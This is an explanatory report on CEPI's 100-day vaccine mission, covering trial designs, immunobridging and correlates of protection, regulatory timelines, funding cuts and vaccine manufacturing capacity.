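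CEPI wants several vaccine platforms ready because none suits every pathogen. Developers can update mRNA vaccines quickly, but these vaccines are sensitive to heat and so harder to deliver in places without reliable freezers. Viral vectors are also quick to update and can give strong, long-lasting immunity, but they are more complicated to manufacture. Protein vaccines take longer to adapt and often need an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. If a new vaccine behaves differently from earlier ones on the same platform, the manufacturer has to rework the process, which uses up the 30 days.

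### Sixty days to test it in people

The immune system limits how fast a trial can go, because a full response takes two to three weeks to develop. A second dose adds another three or four weeks. By CEPI's estimates, a two-dose trial that only measures immune responses would take seven to eight weeks: up to one to enrol volunteers, three or four between doses, two for the immune response to build and up to one for analysis. That just fits into 60 days, but a two-dose trial that counts infections would take 15 or 16 weeks.

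If a vaccine needs only one dose, a trial can count infections within the schedule. CEPI allows one or two weeks for enrolment, at least two before cases start to count, at least one for symptoms to appear, at least two for people to become ill enough to need hospital, and about one for analysis. These minimums add up to seven or eight weeks.

It is harder to know in advance whether one dose would protect people well enough. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, case numbers in the vaccinated and placebo groups began to diverge 12 days after the first dose. BioNTech put efficacy between the two doses at 52.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 29.5 to 68.4), barely above the 50 per cent minimum that the FDA had set, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The figure includes the first 12 days, when the vaccine had little time to work, so it probably understates how well one dose could protect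 people in the following weeks. But participants received the second dose too soon for the trial to show how long that protection would have lasted, and CEPI warns that immunity from some single-dose vaccines falls sharply.

#### Counting infections

In an infection-counting trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait to see who falls ill:

efficacy = 1 − (share of vaccinated people who fall ill / share of placebo group who fall ill)

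Pfizer and BioNTech split their volunteers evenly. For the vaccine to be more than 90 per cent effective, at most eight of the 94 cases could have been in the vaccinated group.

The wait depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 40,000 people join a trial, half of them get a vaccine that prevents 95 per cent of cases, and 0.1 per cent of unprotected people fall ill each week. The trial would record about 21 cases a week and reach 94 in four and a half weeks. If only 0.01 per cent fell ill each week, it would take about 45 weeks.

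Więcek points out that doubling the number of volunteers halves the wait, which holds when the infection rate is steady. When infections are growing exponentially, cases in the trial grow with them, so doubling the trial saves only about one doubling time. If infections double every ten days, doubling the trial by adding 40,000 volunteers would bring the result forward by about ten days, and recruiting them takes time.

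A trial needs fewer cases to show that a very effective vaccine works. Phil Krause, a former FDA official, made this argument at a meeting described in *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* (de Moerlooze, Allen and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a trial records 20 cases, only one of them in the vaccinated group. If the vaccine did nothing, each case would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance of a split at least that favourable would be about 1 in 50,000. If the vaccine were 50 per cent effective, the chance would be about 1 in 300. In the busier of the two imaginary trials, 20 cases would occur in about a week.

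Researchers can also run trials where infections are occurring. During the West African Ebola epidemic, a trial in Guinea identified each patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly assigned whole clusters to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later. From ten days after assignment, nobody vaccinated immediately fell ill, while the delayed group had ten cases. The result missed the statistical threshold set in advance, but it supported licensing of the vaccine around the world. Earlier trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone had failed to produce a useful answer, partly because the epidemic was fading.

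#### Human challenge trials

A challenge trial removes the wait by deliberately exposing vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the pathogen under medical supervision. Więcek estimates that one could have shown whether a COVID-19 vaccine worked within weeks, using 100 to 200 people. Some 40,000 people declared themselves willing to take part in one in 2020, but regulators showed little interest in approving vaccines on such evidence. (Więcek advises 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that campaigns for these trials.)

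Setting up a challenge trial safely can take months, which cancels much of the time saved unless the work starts early. The volunteers are young and healthy, so the result may not apply to older people, who are often at greatest risk and respond less well to vaccines. CEPI also notes that volunteers could die if doctors don't yet understand the disease or have a treatment for it. Whooping cough is better suited to challenge trials because an antibiotic can clear the infection. In 2024 the FDA's vaccine advisers agreed that challenge trials could be used to test new whooping-cough vaccines.

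### Inferring protection from the immune response

CEPI's main way to fit the evidence into 60 days is to stop waiting for infections. Immunobridging means inferring that a vaccine protects people from the immune response it produces. In its usual form, as *Approaches to demonstrating the effectiveness of filovirus vaccines* explains, researchers compare the response with that to another vaccine whose efficacy they already know:

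ratio = average antibody level with new vaccine / average antibody level with proven vaccine

If the ratio is high enough, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty, regulators infer that the new vaccine should protect too. A few hundred people can be enough because everyone vaccinated provides a measurement, whereas most people in a trial that counts infections never fall ill.

The method depends on antibodies being a good guide to protection. They are easier to measure than immune cells, but the cells sometimes matter more. Krause also worries that the immune response could weaken gradually from one vaccine to the next. If each of three successive vaccines had to produce only 80 per cent of its predecessor's response, the third could produce about half the original's response and still pass every comparison.

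Taiwan recorded only 525 COVID-19 cases in 2020, too few for a local efficacy trial, so its regulator designed a route to emergency authorisation that compared antibody levels from Taiwanese vaccines with those from a vaccine already in use. *An Immunobridging Study to Evaluate the Neutralizing Antibody Titer in Adults* describes this comparison, called immunobridging, for a protein vaccine, with AstraZeneca's as the benchmark. According to *Calibration of two validated SARS-CoV-2 pseudovirus neutralization assays for COVID-19 vaccine evaluation*, the FDA and WHO also recommended immunobridging for boosters, new age groups and new variants. This record is encouraging, but in each case an earlier trial had shown, by counting infections, that a COVID-19 vaccine worked.

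The first vaccine against a new virus has no such benchmark. In *Priorities for rapid and cost-effective vaccines to improve outbreak responses* (2025), Sarah Gilbert, who led the design of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, says developers in 2020 didn't know what immune response to aim for because there was no vaccine against any of the four coronaviruses that regularly infect people. They had early immune data by July 2020 and then spent several more months finding out whether that response prevented disease.

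One possible substitute is a correlate of protection, a measurement that predicts whether a vaccinated person is immune. For rabies, doctors accept an antibody level above 0.5 international units per millilitre. *Correlates of Protection, Thresholds of Protection, and Immunobridging* points out that no equivalent threshold works across all COVID-19 antibody tests, because laboratories have not standardised them. A correlate can also be harder to find when a vaccine is very effective, because researchers need to compare people who were protected with people who weren't, and very few vaccinated people fall into the second group.

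Another substitute is to infer protection from animal studies, as regulators did when they approved a recent vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Researchers gave monkeys antibodies from vaccinated people and found the level that protected the animals. In trials, 98 per cent of people aged 12 to 64 reached the agreed threshold within 22 days, as did 87 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Measuring antibodies this way would fit easily into a 60-day trial, but only because researchers had already established the threshold.

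Animal data can also mislead. Regulators approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat largely on animal data, but it later did not show a benefit in randomised trials against mpox. Partly because of that failure, European regulators, WHO and CEPI held a workshop in November 2025. Participants concluded that animal studies remain essential when human trials aren't possible, but that an immune marker that works for one pathogen or platform may not work for another. Approval based on animal data can be slow too. The maker of the anthrax vaccine BioThrax needed about 13 years to collect its evidence and complete the process under the FDA's animal rule.

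Other vaccines approved on immune evidence have done well, including the hepatitis B vaccine and the meningitis C vaccine that Britain introduced on antibody data alone. The modern smallpox vaccine, licensed on animal and immune data, protected people in the 2022 mpox outbreak, but estimates of its effectiveness after one dose ranged from 35 to 89 per cent. On this record, a strong immune response is good evidence that a vaccine will give some protection, but weaker evidence of how much.

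### Ten days to decide

CEPI allows ten days for the last step, expecting the regulator to complete its review in about a week and leaving a few days to spare. Officials can work that fast only if they have been reading the data throughout the trial and have already agreed with developers which trial designs and results they will accept. Britain authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine 14 days after the companies announced their final result, so ten days is ambitious but not outlandish for a well-staffed agency.

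Many countries would struggle to authorise a vaccine that quickly. Hoath, Hacker and Skerritt, in *The Next Public Health Emergency*, describe two CEPI workshops in 2025 with participants from more than 30 countries. Participants wanted every country to have a legal route to emergency authorisation and regulators to inspect important factories before an emergency. They also recommended that smaller agencies rely on other agencies' reviews. A country without these arrangements could authorise a vaccine months after the first country does.

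The first authorisation would be narrower than those regulators granted in late 2020. CEPI proposes that regulators first authorise the vaccine for people at the highest risk, based on immune response and early safety data, and extend it to others as evidence of efficacy arrives.

The same uncertain vaccine could be a good choice for older people and a bad one for young adults, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20 per cent of a population will catch the virus in the next few months. Regulators think there is a 60 per cent chance that the vaccine works, in which case it prevents 80 per cent of deaths. They also cannot rule out a serious side effect in 1 person in 1,000. Among 100,000 older people with a 5 per cent risk of dying if infected, vaccination would prevent an expected 480 deaths and could cause up to 100 serious side effects. Among 100,000 young adults with a 0.02 per cent risk,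 it would prevent about two deaths and could still cause up to 100 serious side effects.

### What China and Russia did in 2020

Three emergency authorisations in 2020, two by China and one by Russia, come close to what CEPI has in mind. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine on 22 July, day 193, a week after its late-stage trial began, and Sinovac's on day 231. Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August, day 213, which was 27 days before its late-stage trial started. All three decisions were based on safety and immune response, without any efficacy results. Regulators in both countries required late-stage trials afterwards.

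CEPI treats these cases as a precedent and says that the early approvals caused no evident harm. No strict regulator gave such early approval. WHO eventually listed both Chinese vaccines for emergency use, which suggests that the immune data had been broadly right, but it had not listed Sputnik V by October 2022. Three vaccines against one virus are also a small sample, and the absence of evident harm is weak evidence unless someone was looking carefully for harm.

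China first authorised a vaccine 133 days before Britain did, but still took 193 days, nearly twice the 100-day target. Sinopharm needed 92 days to reach its first volunteer and another 101 to get through early trials and review. Authorising a vaccine without an efficacy result removes the largest single delay, but a developer would also need a prototype to reach the first volunteer sooner and existing safety data to shorten the early trials and review.

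Early authorisation at home did not bring early access abroad either. Many countries depend on WHO's listing for their own decisions, and WHO listed Sinopharm's vaccine only on day 482, almost ten months after China authorised it.

Western governments had a more limited option, compassionate use, which lets a doctor request an unapproved product for a particular patient. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, encouraged vaccine companies to use this route for care homes in the summer of 2020, but none did.

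### Safety and public trust

Small, short trials miss rare side effects. If none of *n* vaccinated volunteers has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial with 3,000 vaccinated people could therefore rule out a reaction that affects more than 1 in 1,000, while the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, in which roughly 20,000 people received the vaccine, could rule out one that affects more than about 1 in 7,000. Neither would reliably detect a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000. Even a full late-stage trial can miss the rarest reactions, but without one, researchers could also miss much more common ones.

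Side effects can also take time to appear. In 2020, the FDA required two months of follow-up after the last dose. With doses three weeks apart, the first volunteer in a trial would finish follow-up about 81 days after the first dose. If that volunteer started on day 30, follow-up would end on day 111, so a two-dose vaccine on this schedule could not meet both the FDA's 2020 rule and the 100-day target.

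CEPI replies that much of the safety evidence can exist before the outbreak. If thousands of people have already received other vaccines on the same platform, regulators know a good deal about reactions to the parts that don't change. This is a strong argument for familiar platforms, but it applies less well to the new, pathogen-specific part, which could cause problems of its own. CEPI mentions vaccine-enhanced disease, in which vaccination makes a later infection worse, and hopes that better knowledge of each virus family will help developers predict it.

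CEPI also says trials must continue after the first authorisation. This is difficult because once people can get a vaccine that may save their lives, fewer will accept a placebo, and ethics committees may object to offering one. De Moerlooze and colleagues add that regulators approved several COVID-19 vaccines on condition that their makers study how well they worked, but so few people used these vaccines that the studies were impossible.

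Health services can get round this problem while doses are scarce by choosing at random who gets the first appointments, then comparing people vaccinated early with those still waiting. Nobody misses out on a dose they would otherwise have had. But the trial has to be ready on the first day of vaccination, because the comparison ends once there are enough doses for everyone.

The objection about public trust may be the hardest to answer with data. People could reasonably hesitate over a vaccine not yet shown to prevent the disease, and a failure could make them more suspicious of the next one. CEPI accepts this risk and calls for steady investment in public confidence. Hoath and colleagues recommend strong systems for reporting side effects and open explanations of regulators' decisions. Both are sensible, but a government would still not know how much speed to trade for confidence. CEPI's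 2022 report says the trade-offs between safety and efficacy still need a full assessment.

### When 100 days is out of reach

CEPI's schedule applies to a favourable case, such as a new coronavirus closely related to those that caused SARS and COVID-19. Developers would already know a suitable dose and have a good idea of its safety, so they could go straight to a large trial.

If the virus is related to a prototype but there is little human data on the candidate vaccine, developers have to run an early trial first. Kim and colleagues estimate at least 150 to 180 days in this case. For a virus unrelated to any prototype, they estimate at least 200 to 230 days, which they call the theoretical minimum with current practices. In an especially dangerous outbreak, developers could start making trial doses before they had shown that the design produced immunity, which might cut the longer estimate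 to 150 to 180 days. They would risk spending their first weeks of production on a vaccine that didn't work.

The schedule can also fail with a familiar virus. One dose may not be enough, or the disease may take so long to develop that eight weeks is too short to count cases. An outbreak may fade before a trial can produce a result. CEPI would start development anyway, because nobody can tell early which outbreaks will fade, and the data could help in a later one. If the disease is mild, regulators would have little reason to accept a vaccine without proof that it works.

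Vaccine designers need to know which part of a virus the immune system should attack, and for some virus families they don't. CEPI's example is HIV, for which decades of research had produced no vaccine by 2022, when CEPI published its schedule. With a virus like that, the first 30 days would end without a vaccine to test.

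## Preparing vaccines before the outbreak

CEPI's schedule of 30 days to adapt a prototype, 60 to test it and 10 to authorise it works only if five things already exist on day zero:

- prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic;
- trial sites with trained staff and agreed protocols;
- markers of protection, also called correlates of protection;
- shared laboratory tests, so that results from different vaccines and countries are comparable;
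- regulators' agreement on what evidence they will accept.

All five take years to build. The world had a head start in 2020 because the new virus came from a family that scientists had studied for nearly two decades.

### The years behind a two-day design

Moderna and US government scientists could settle on a design within two days of the sequence release because they already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, caused by a coronavirus, had drawn attention to the spike protein that such viruses use to enter cells. The outbreak ended before anyone had a vaccine, and interest faded until another coronavirus disease, MERS, appeared in 2012. The spike changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the earlier shape. By 2017 researchers had found two small changes that hold the MERS spike in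 that shape. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccines both used the same changes.

The mRNA technology took longer. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of the building blocks of mRNA made it much less likely to cause inflammation. Researchers also needed fatty particles to carry the mRNA into cells, and Moderna did not test an mRNA vaccine in people until 2015. Oxford had a similar head start. In 2018 it began human trials of a MERS vaccine that used the same viral vector as its later COVID-19 vaccine.

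The two-day design therefore depended on about five years of work on MERS and at least ten on mRNA. Vaccine designers would have been much less prepared for a virus from a neglected family.

### Prototype vaccines

To make a prototype, researchers choose a representative virus, work out which part of it the immune system should attack, and design a vaccine around that part. They test the vaccine in animals and then in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials study doses and immune responses in more people, and phase 3 trials test whether the vaccine prevents disease. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) recommends taking the vaccines in a library through phase 1 or 2, which would give developers a safety record and a likely dose before an outbreak.

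A reasonable estimate is that developing a vaccine for a virus family scientists already understand fairly well takes five to eight years. Researchers had a stable MERS spike protein five years after the virus was discovered, and Oxford's first human trial of a MERS vaccine came six years after the discovery. CEPI made Nipah, a deadly virus carried by bats, one of its first targets in 2017, and the world's first phase 2 trial of a Nipah vaccine came in 2025. Teams can work on several families at once, so a library of vaccines need not take much longer than the slowest vaccine in it.

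Failures account for most of the cost. In 2018 Gouglas and colleagues estimated that taking one vaccine from animal tests to the middle of phase 2 costs $31 million to $68 million if nothing goes wrong. Including the candidates that fail along the way raises the estimate to between $319 million and $469 million. Getting one vaccine that far for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost at least $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

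CEPI now has projects on 13 virus families, according to IPPS. CEPI is also working with Oxford and the Serum Institute of India on a reserve of trial doses of Nipah vaccine, which doctors could use in the next outbreak. But a vaccine against one member of a family may not protect against another. A vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola virus has been approved for years, yet Bundibugyo virus still had no licensed vaccine in September 2026, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

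### Trial sites and shared tests

A trial site needs experienced staff, a laboratory, a way to manage data and an ethics committee that can decide quickly. Before an outbreak, researchers can write a master protocol with blanks for the pathogen and the vaccine, and ask regulators and ethics committees to approve most of it. WHO, CEPI and several trial networks were testing this approach in 2025.

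Writing a protocol may take only months, but building a dependable trial site from scratch probably takes two to five years, because new staff must be trained and then run enough ordinary trials to become good at the work. Most of the cost is salaries, which continue as long as the site does. One recent call for projects to strengthen sites in poorer countries offered up to €2 million in total, which would not pay for many staff.

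Existing trial capacity is uneven across Africa. IPPS counted the trials run there between 2020 and 2025 that tested products against its priority pathogens. South Africa had 407, about 40 per cent of the total, while North Africa had almost none outside Egypt and Tunisia. Kenya had 107, but Kenyan institutions led only five. Foreign-led trials keep local staff in practice between outbreaks, but a funder in another country can end them.

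Shared tests depend on laboratories using the same methods and comparing their results with the same reference samples. CEPI has a network of laboratories that do this, which it started in 2020 with existing facilities. Adding a laboratory to such a network might take a year or two, or much less if the laboratory already does similar work. Each virus still needs its own test. Storing blood from recovered or vaccinated people for these tests costs much less than a vaccine trial, but someone has to collect it while the virus is still circulating.

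### Markers of protection and regulators' agreement

Markers of protection have the least predictable build time. Finding one usually means waiting for enough people to be infected, which could take decades for a virus that causes a small outbreak every few years. IPPS found no new markers in the past year that were widely accepted by scientists. Several groups are trying to speed up the search. Wellcome and CEPI, for example, have launched a framework to help regulators use early efficacy data, and researchers at Oxford and the Ellison Institute are using AI to predict markers from human challenge trials. The cost also varies widely. Measuring antibodies adds little to the cost of a trial that is already running, but a new efficacy trial can be expensive because it can involve tens of thousands of people.

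Without a marker, regulators can still prepare by agreeing on which combination of animal, immune and safety data they would accept. They can also use platform master files, which hold data on the parts of a platform that stay the same from one vaccine to the next. A developer submits this data once and refers to it in later applications.

Changing the rules in one country can take a year or two, but aligning them across many countries takes much longer. African governments began coordinating their medicines rules in 2009, but this effort became part of an operating African Medicines Agency only in 2025. Twenty-four African Union members had still not ratified the agency's treaty. Funding for regulatory work mostly pays for reviewers and shared computer systems, and IPPS considers the agency's long-term funding uncertain.

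Regulators have made some progress. Nine African agencies now meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning regulator, and 19 regulators worldwide are piloting a system for reviewing the same application in parallel. CEPI is working with PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, on regulation and vaccine safety in the region. The FDA published draft guidance on platform technologies in May 2024, but as of January 2026 IPPS had seen no further announcements about implementing it.

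### What the 2026 scorecard found

IPPS's scorecard follows 13 viruses from 11 priority families. Hantaviruses were the only family without a vaccine in human trials.

| Family | Viruses or diseases tracked | Vaccines in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coronaviruses | COVID-19, MERS | Approved for COVID-19; phase 2 for MERS |
| Filoviruses | Ebola, Marburg | Approved for Zaire Ebola virus; phase 2 for Sudan virus |
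| Orthomyxoviruses | H5N1 bird flu | 18 approved; ten more in trials |
| Poxviruses | Mpox | In use; children's version in phase 3 |
| Togaviruses | Chikungunya | Two approved, one of which the US has suspended |
| Paramyxoviruses | Nipah | First phase 2 trial |
| Arenaviruses | Lassa fever | Phase 2; two other candidates inactive |
| Phenuiviruses | Rift Valley fever | Phase 2 |
| Flaviviruses | Zika | New candidate in phase 1; a phase 2 candidate inactive |
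| Nairoviruses | Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever | New candidate in phase 1 |
| Hantaviruses | Hantaan | None in trials; seven in earlier research |

Most vaccine candidates are still in phase 1, so the pipeline is weaker than it looks. Ten vaccines entered phase 1 during the year, four of them for COVID-19, and eight entered phase 2, five of them for COVID-19. Only one, a children's version of an mpox vaccine, reached phase 3, and it did so during an mpox epidemic. IPPS found no sign that developers had used immune markers or the FDA's animal rule to show that a vaccine works when there are too few infections to test it in people.

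Excluding COVID-19 and the two viruses new to the scorecard, the number of active candidates fell. This was partly because IPPS applied a stricter method and removed candidates with no sign of work in the past three years, but some programmes had stopped. All three MERS treatments in human trials had become inactive. The developer of the only late-stage Marburg test had closed, and a company working on an mpox treatment had switched to metabolic disease. H5N1 had no treatment in human trials, although the virus had spread through American poultry and dairy herds.

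Funding was already falling before the American cuts of 2025. In the 2024 financial year, research spending on COVID-19 fell by 18 per cent to $1.5 billion, and spending on the other priority pathogens fell by 29 per cent. Funding for treatments fell by 39 per cent, after falling by 63 per cent the year before. Funding for vaccines fell by only 8 per cent, because the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) provided an extra $382 million, which offset a $342 million fall in funding from industry. Funding for platform technologies rose by 21 per cent.

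The United States provided essentially all the recorded research funding for MERS and Marburg, 97 per cent for Lassa and 88 per cent for Nipah. If the US government withdrew that funding, most of the world's work on these diseases could end.

### The American cuts of 2025

In August 2025 BARDA ended 22 mRNA projects, including an inhalable powder vaccine. The US government valued the projects at $500 million, but IPPS thinks this was probably the most the contracts could have paid, so the amount withdrawn may have been smaller. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad attributes the decision to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and calls it a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. American developers had 72 per cent of the mRNA candidates in human trials, so other countries could not easily replace the lost work.

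The government also closed Project NextGen, a BARDA programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, along with a set of antiviral research centres that had about $577 million in funding. It dismantled the aid agency USAID, which disrupted a three-year, $150 million commitment to CEPI. Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose scientists had helped Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine, were ordered to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

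Some American funding has returned, but not for the mRNA projects. In August 2026 BARDA added $50 million to a competition for antiviral drugs that work against several related viruses, bringing it to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). The total is about a quarter of the closed antiviral centres' funding, and the nine teams that won the opening stage are still early in drug discovery. The government also said it would release $600 million that Congress had set aside for Gavi, an alliance that buys routine vaccines for children in poorer countries.

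### What experts thought could be built

Many specialists doubted the mission even before these cuts. *Pandemic preparedness and response* (Pencelli, Clemens and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 85 experts in vaccines and public health, conducted between September and November 2023. Of the 57 from high-income countries, 57.9 per cent expected the mission to fail and 26.3 per cent to succeed. The 27 from low- and middle-income countries were more hopeful, with 51.9 per cent expecting success and 18.5 per cent failure.

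The survey respondents' reasons are more useful than the totals, which don't give a probability of success. The researchers chose whom to invite, CEPI's own specialists helped write the questions, and each person in the smaller group counts for almost four percentage points.

Respondents were most doubtful about finding markers of protection. Ninety-four per cent said that identifying one within 100 days would be difficult or impossible, and that CEPI should give this work lower priority. But the schedule relies on immune responses to fit the evidence into 60 days. If the respondents are right, researchers have to find markers for each virus family before an outbreak, or regulators have to act without them. Respondents also wanted everyone to agree in advance on the minimum evidence needed before vaccination starts, because they did not expect efficacy results by day 100.

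About 84 per cent of respondents thought it would be difficult to build lasting manufacturing capacity around the world. Respondents were more positive about prototype libraries, surveillance, and networks of trial sites and laboratories, but only 31 to 47 per cent called each of these technically feasible. Pencelli and colleagues recommend starting with these three. All 85 respondents worried about money, and two-thirds considered it the most serious obstacle.

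### CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031

CEPI's next five-year strategy, CEPI 3.0, would fund much of the same work, including vaccines against dangerous virus families, platforms that developers can adapt quickly, and networks for research, manufacturing and regulation. The strategy needs $3.6 billion, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*. CEPI had $1.1 billion when it launched the appeal, made up of early pledges from Germany and money carried over from charities such as the Gates Foundation and Wellcome. It is asking donors for the other $2.5 billion.

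In May the European Union committed €73.7 million and Singapore $12 million, as CEPI (2026) announced at the World Health Assembly. In September Britain pledged up to $134 million, Norway $106 million and Ethiopia a much smaller sum, according to CEPI (2026). Together these pledges total about an eighth of the $2.5 billion, though some of the EU's money is for 2026, before the new plan begins.

CEPI also fell short at its previous fundraising summit, in 2022, when it raised just over $1.5 billion of the $3.5 billion it wanted, Devex reported. Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, expected more money to follow, because some partners were not ready to announce anything and others had pledged for only part of the period. More could follow this time too, but CEPI can't safely hire people or sign five-year contracts with money it only hopes to receive.

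### How readiness decays

A prototype vaccine needs upkeep after it has passed a trial. Stored doses expire, contracts with manufacturers run out, and the people who know how to make and test the vaccine move to other jobs. More than three-quarters of the experts in the survey thought surveillance systems, trial networks and factories would fail unless regular work kept them "warm". Bennett and Embry also suggest drills.

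An interruption in funding can leave a vaccine library smaller for years after the money returns. A programme that finishes two prototype vaccines a year, each usable for five years, would level off at a library of ten. If funding stopped for two years, the library would shrink to six. It would stay at six for the first three years after funding resumed, because the two new vaccines each year would only replace two that expired. Getting back to ten would take another two years. Real programmes would probably recover more slowly, because they would also have to hire new staff.

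The need to prepare vaccines before an outbreak is the best argument for steady funding. In the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), Jimmy Rosen, who runs the antiviral research group READDI, calls preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem". He has an interest in saying so, and finding markers of protection is also a science problem. But he is right that money spent in bursts after each outbreak buys much less readiness than the same amount spread evenly.

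### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

The strongest case against spending more on preparedness is that children are dying now of diseases for which vaccines already exist. In its current five-year period, Gavi aims to reach 500 million children and prevent 8 to 9 million deaths (Gavi, 2026). If that costs about $12 billion, close to Gavi's original budget, each death prevented costs roughly $1,300 to $1,500. At that price, spending the $3.6 billion for CEPI's plan on Gavi's work instead would prevent 2.4 to 2.7 million deaths.

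CEPI's plan probably doesn't match this if we count only the lives it would save. Pencelli and colleagues cite a model that puts the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at 27.5 per cent over ten years. Even if the plan guaranteed a vaccine in 100 days, multiplying that chance by the 8.3 million deaths in Imperial College's estimate gives an expected 2.3 million deaths averted over the decade. If the plan only raised the chance of having a vaccine that quickly by 30 percentage points, the expected number would be about 700,000.

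These sums are rough, and several things could change the answer. A pandemic could be much worse than COVID-19, and a well-kept library would be useful for more than ten years. Gavi's next billion dollars might also save fewer lives than its average billion, because the children it has not yet reached are often the hardest to reach. On the other hand, CEPI's $3.6 billion doesn't cover everything a 100-day response needs, such as enough factories to supply the world.

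Counting the wider damage helps CEPI's case much more. CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year. Its plan costs about $720 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it reduced those losses by about 0.1%. It could still be a good investment even if the estimate is several times too high.

The answer therefore depends partly on which budget the money comes from. Taking it from child vaccination could cause more deaths than it prevents, but a finance or defence ministry trying to avoid the next lockdown has good reason to fund preparedness from its own budget. A report by CEPI, the research institute RAND Europe and Brown University proposes that defence and health departments plan such investments together, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026). So far, money has tended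 to move towards defence instead. Britain, for example, plans to cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by April 2027 and spend the savings on defence.

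## Manufacturing and delivering enough doses

After regulators authorise a vaccine, manufacturers have to make billions of doses and health services have to deliver them. With COVID-19, this took longer than developing the vaccine. The first person outside a trial received a dose on 8 December 2020, 11 months after the sequence release. By May 2022, 17 months later, at least one dose had reached 80 per cent of people in rich countries but only 16 per cent in low-income ones, according to *From Product Availability to Population Protection* (Ikoona, Namulemo and colleagues, 2026).

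### From raw materials to an injection

All vaccines go through much the same steps. Manufacturers check the raw materials, make and purify the active ingredient, and mix it with stabilisers and other ingredients. They then fill vials, test the finished product and ship it, usually refrigerated or frozen. Platforms differ mainly in how manufacturers make the active ingredient.

To make an mRNA vaccine, manufacturers use enzymes to copy a DNA template into mRNA, which takes hours. They then purify the mRNA and mix it with lipids, fatty molecules that form a protective particle around it. Viral-vector and protein vaccines take longer because manufacturers must first grow large numbers of cells. For viral-vector vaccines, these cells produce the harmless carrier virus. For Novavax's protein vaccine, moth cells make the coronavirus spike protein, which the company mixes with an adjuvant derived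 from the bark of a Chilean tree.

| Platform | Source of the active ingredient | Scarce materials in the pandemic | Long-term storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Enzymes copying a DNA template | Lipids, template DNA | −90 to −60 °C (Pfizer-BioNTech); −50 to −15 °C (Moderna) |
| Viral vector | Cells that grow a carrier virus | Filters, bioreactor bags | 2 to 8 °C |
| Protein | Cells that make part of the pathogen | Filters, bioreactor bags, adjuvants | 2 to 8 °C |

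*Stability Preparedness* (Schnetzinger, Clénet and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a manufacturer that knows its platform well could make and release a large batch in about five weeks. This estimate covers platforms in general, so mRNA should be at the quicker end. Testing can take up a large share of production time on any platform. Complex vaccines that protect against several strains or diseases can take 12 to 36 months from start to finish (Shafira and McDonnell, 2025, *What We Know (and Don’t Know) About Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*).

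The five weeks delay the first doses but do not limit later output, because a factory can start new batches before it has finished the earlier ones. Monthly output depends on how many production lines are running and on whichever input is scarcest. One expert told Shafira and McDonnell that a vaccine can need 200 to 300 components. Lipids ran short in early 2021. *Unpacking the mRNA Supply Chain* (Lopes de Abreu, Mpande and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a few companies make the specialised materials for mRNA vaccines. Makers of gene therapies also compete for the template DNA.

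Filling vials can hold up a vaccine that factories have already made in bulk. In a CEPI survey, a quarter of manufacturers faced possible constraints at this stage. Glass vials and stoppers were scarce during the pandemic, so companies stretched the supply by putting several doses in each vial.

Shelf life is a less obvious problem for a 100-day vaccine. Regulators normally want at least six months of data on how well a vaccine keeps, but Schnetzinger and colleagues calculate that a 100-day schedule leaves time for about two. A vaccine authorised on so little data would get an early expiry date, while delivery to remote areas needs a shelf life of about six months. Schnetzinger and colleagues propose predicting shelf life from earlier vaccines on the same platform and extending the expiry date as data come in. The limit on how long clinics can keep the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in an ordinary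 refrigerator has risen in a similar way, from five days to ten weeks.

### How production grew

Manufacturers had made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024). That averages roughly 900 million a month over the year, although supply was much tighter in the early months. Pfizer-BioNTech and AstraZeneca each accounted for about 3 billion doses, and Moderna shipped 807 million. Regulators had authorised 32 vaccines by then, but King argues that only these three and the Sinovac and Sinopharm vaccines had much effect on the pandemic. All five makers could expand production quickly.

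None of the vaccine manufacturers had time to build a conventional factory, so they adapted existing ones. Pfizer needed to mix mRNA with lipids on a far larger scale than before. Designing a bigger mixer would have taken too long, so engineers ran many small ones side by side. The company also began making one of the scarce lipids itself. Moderna relied on contract manufacturers, which added identical production modules one at a time, but a shortage of trained staff delayed some deliveries to Europe.

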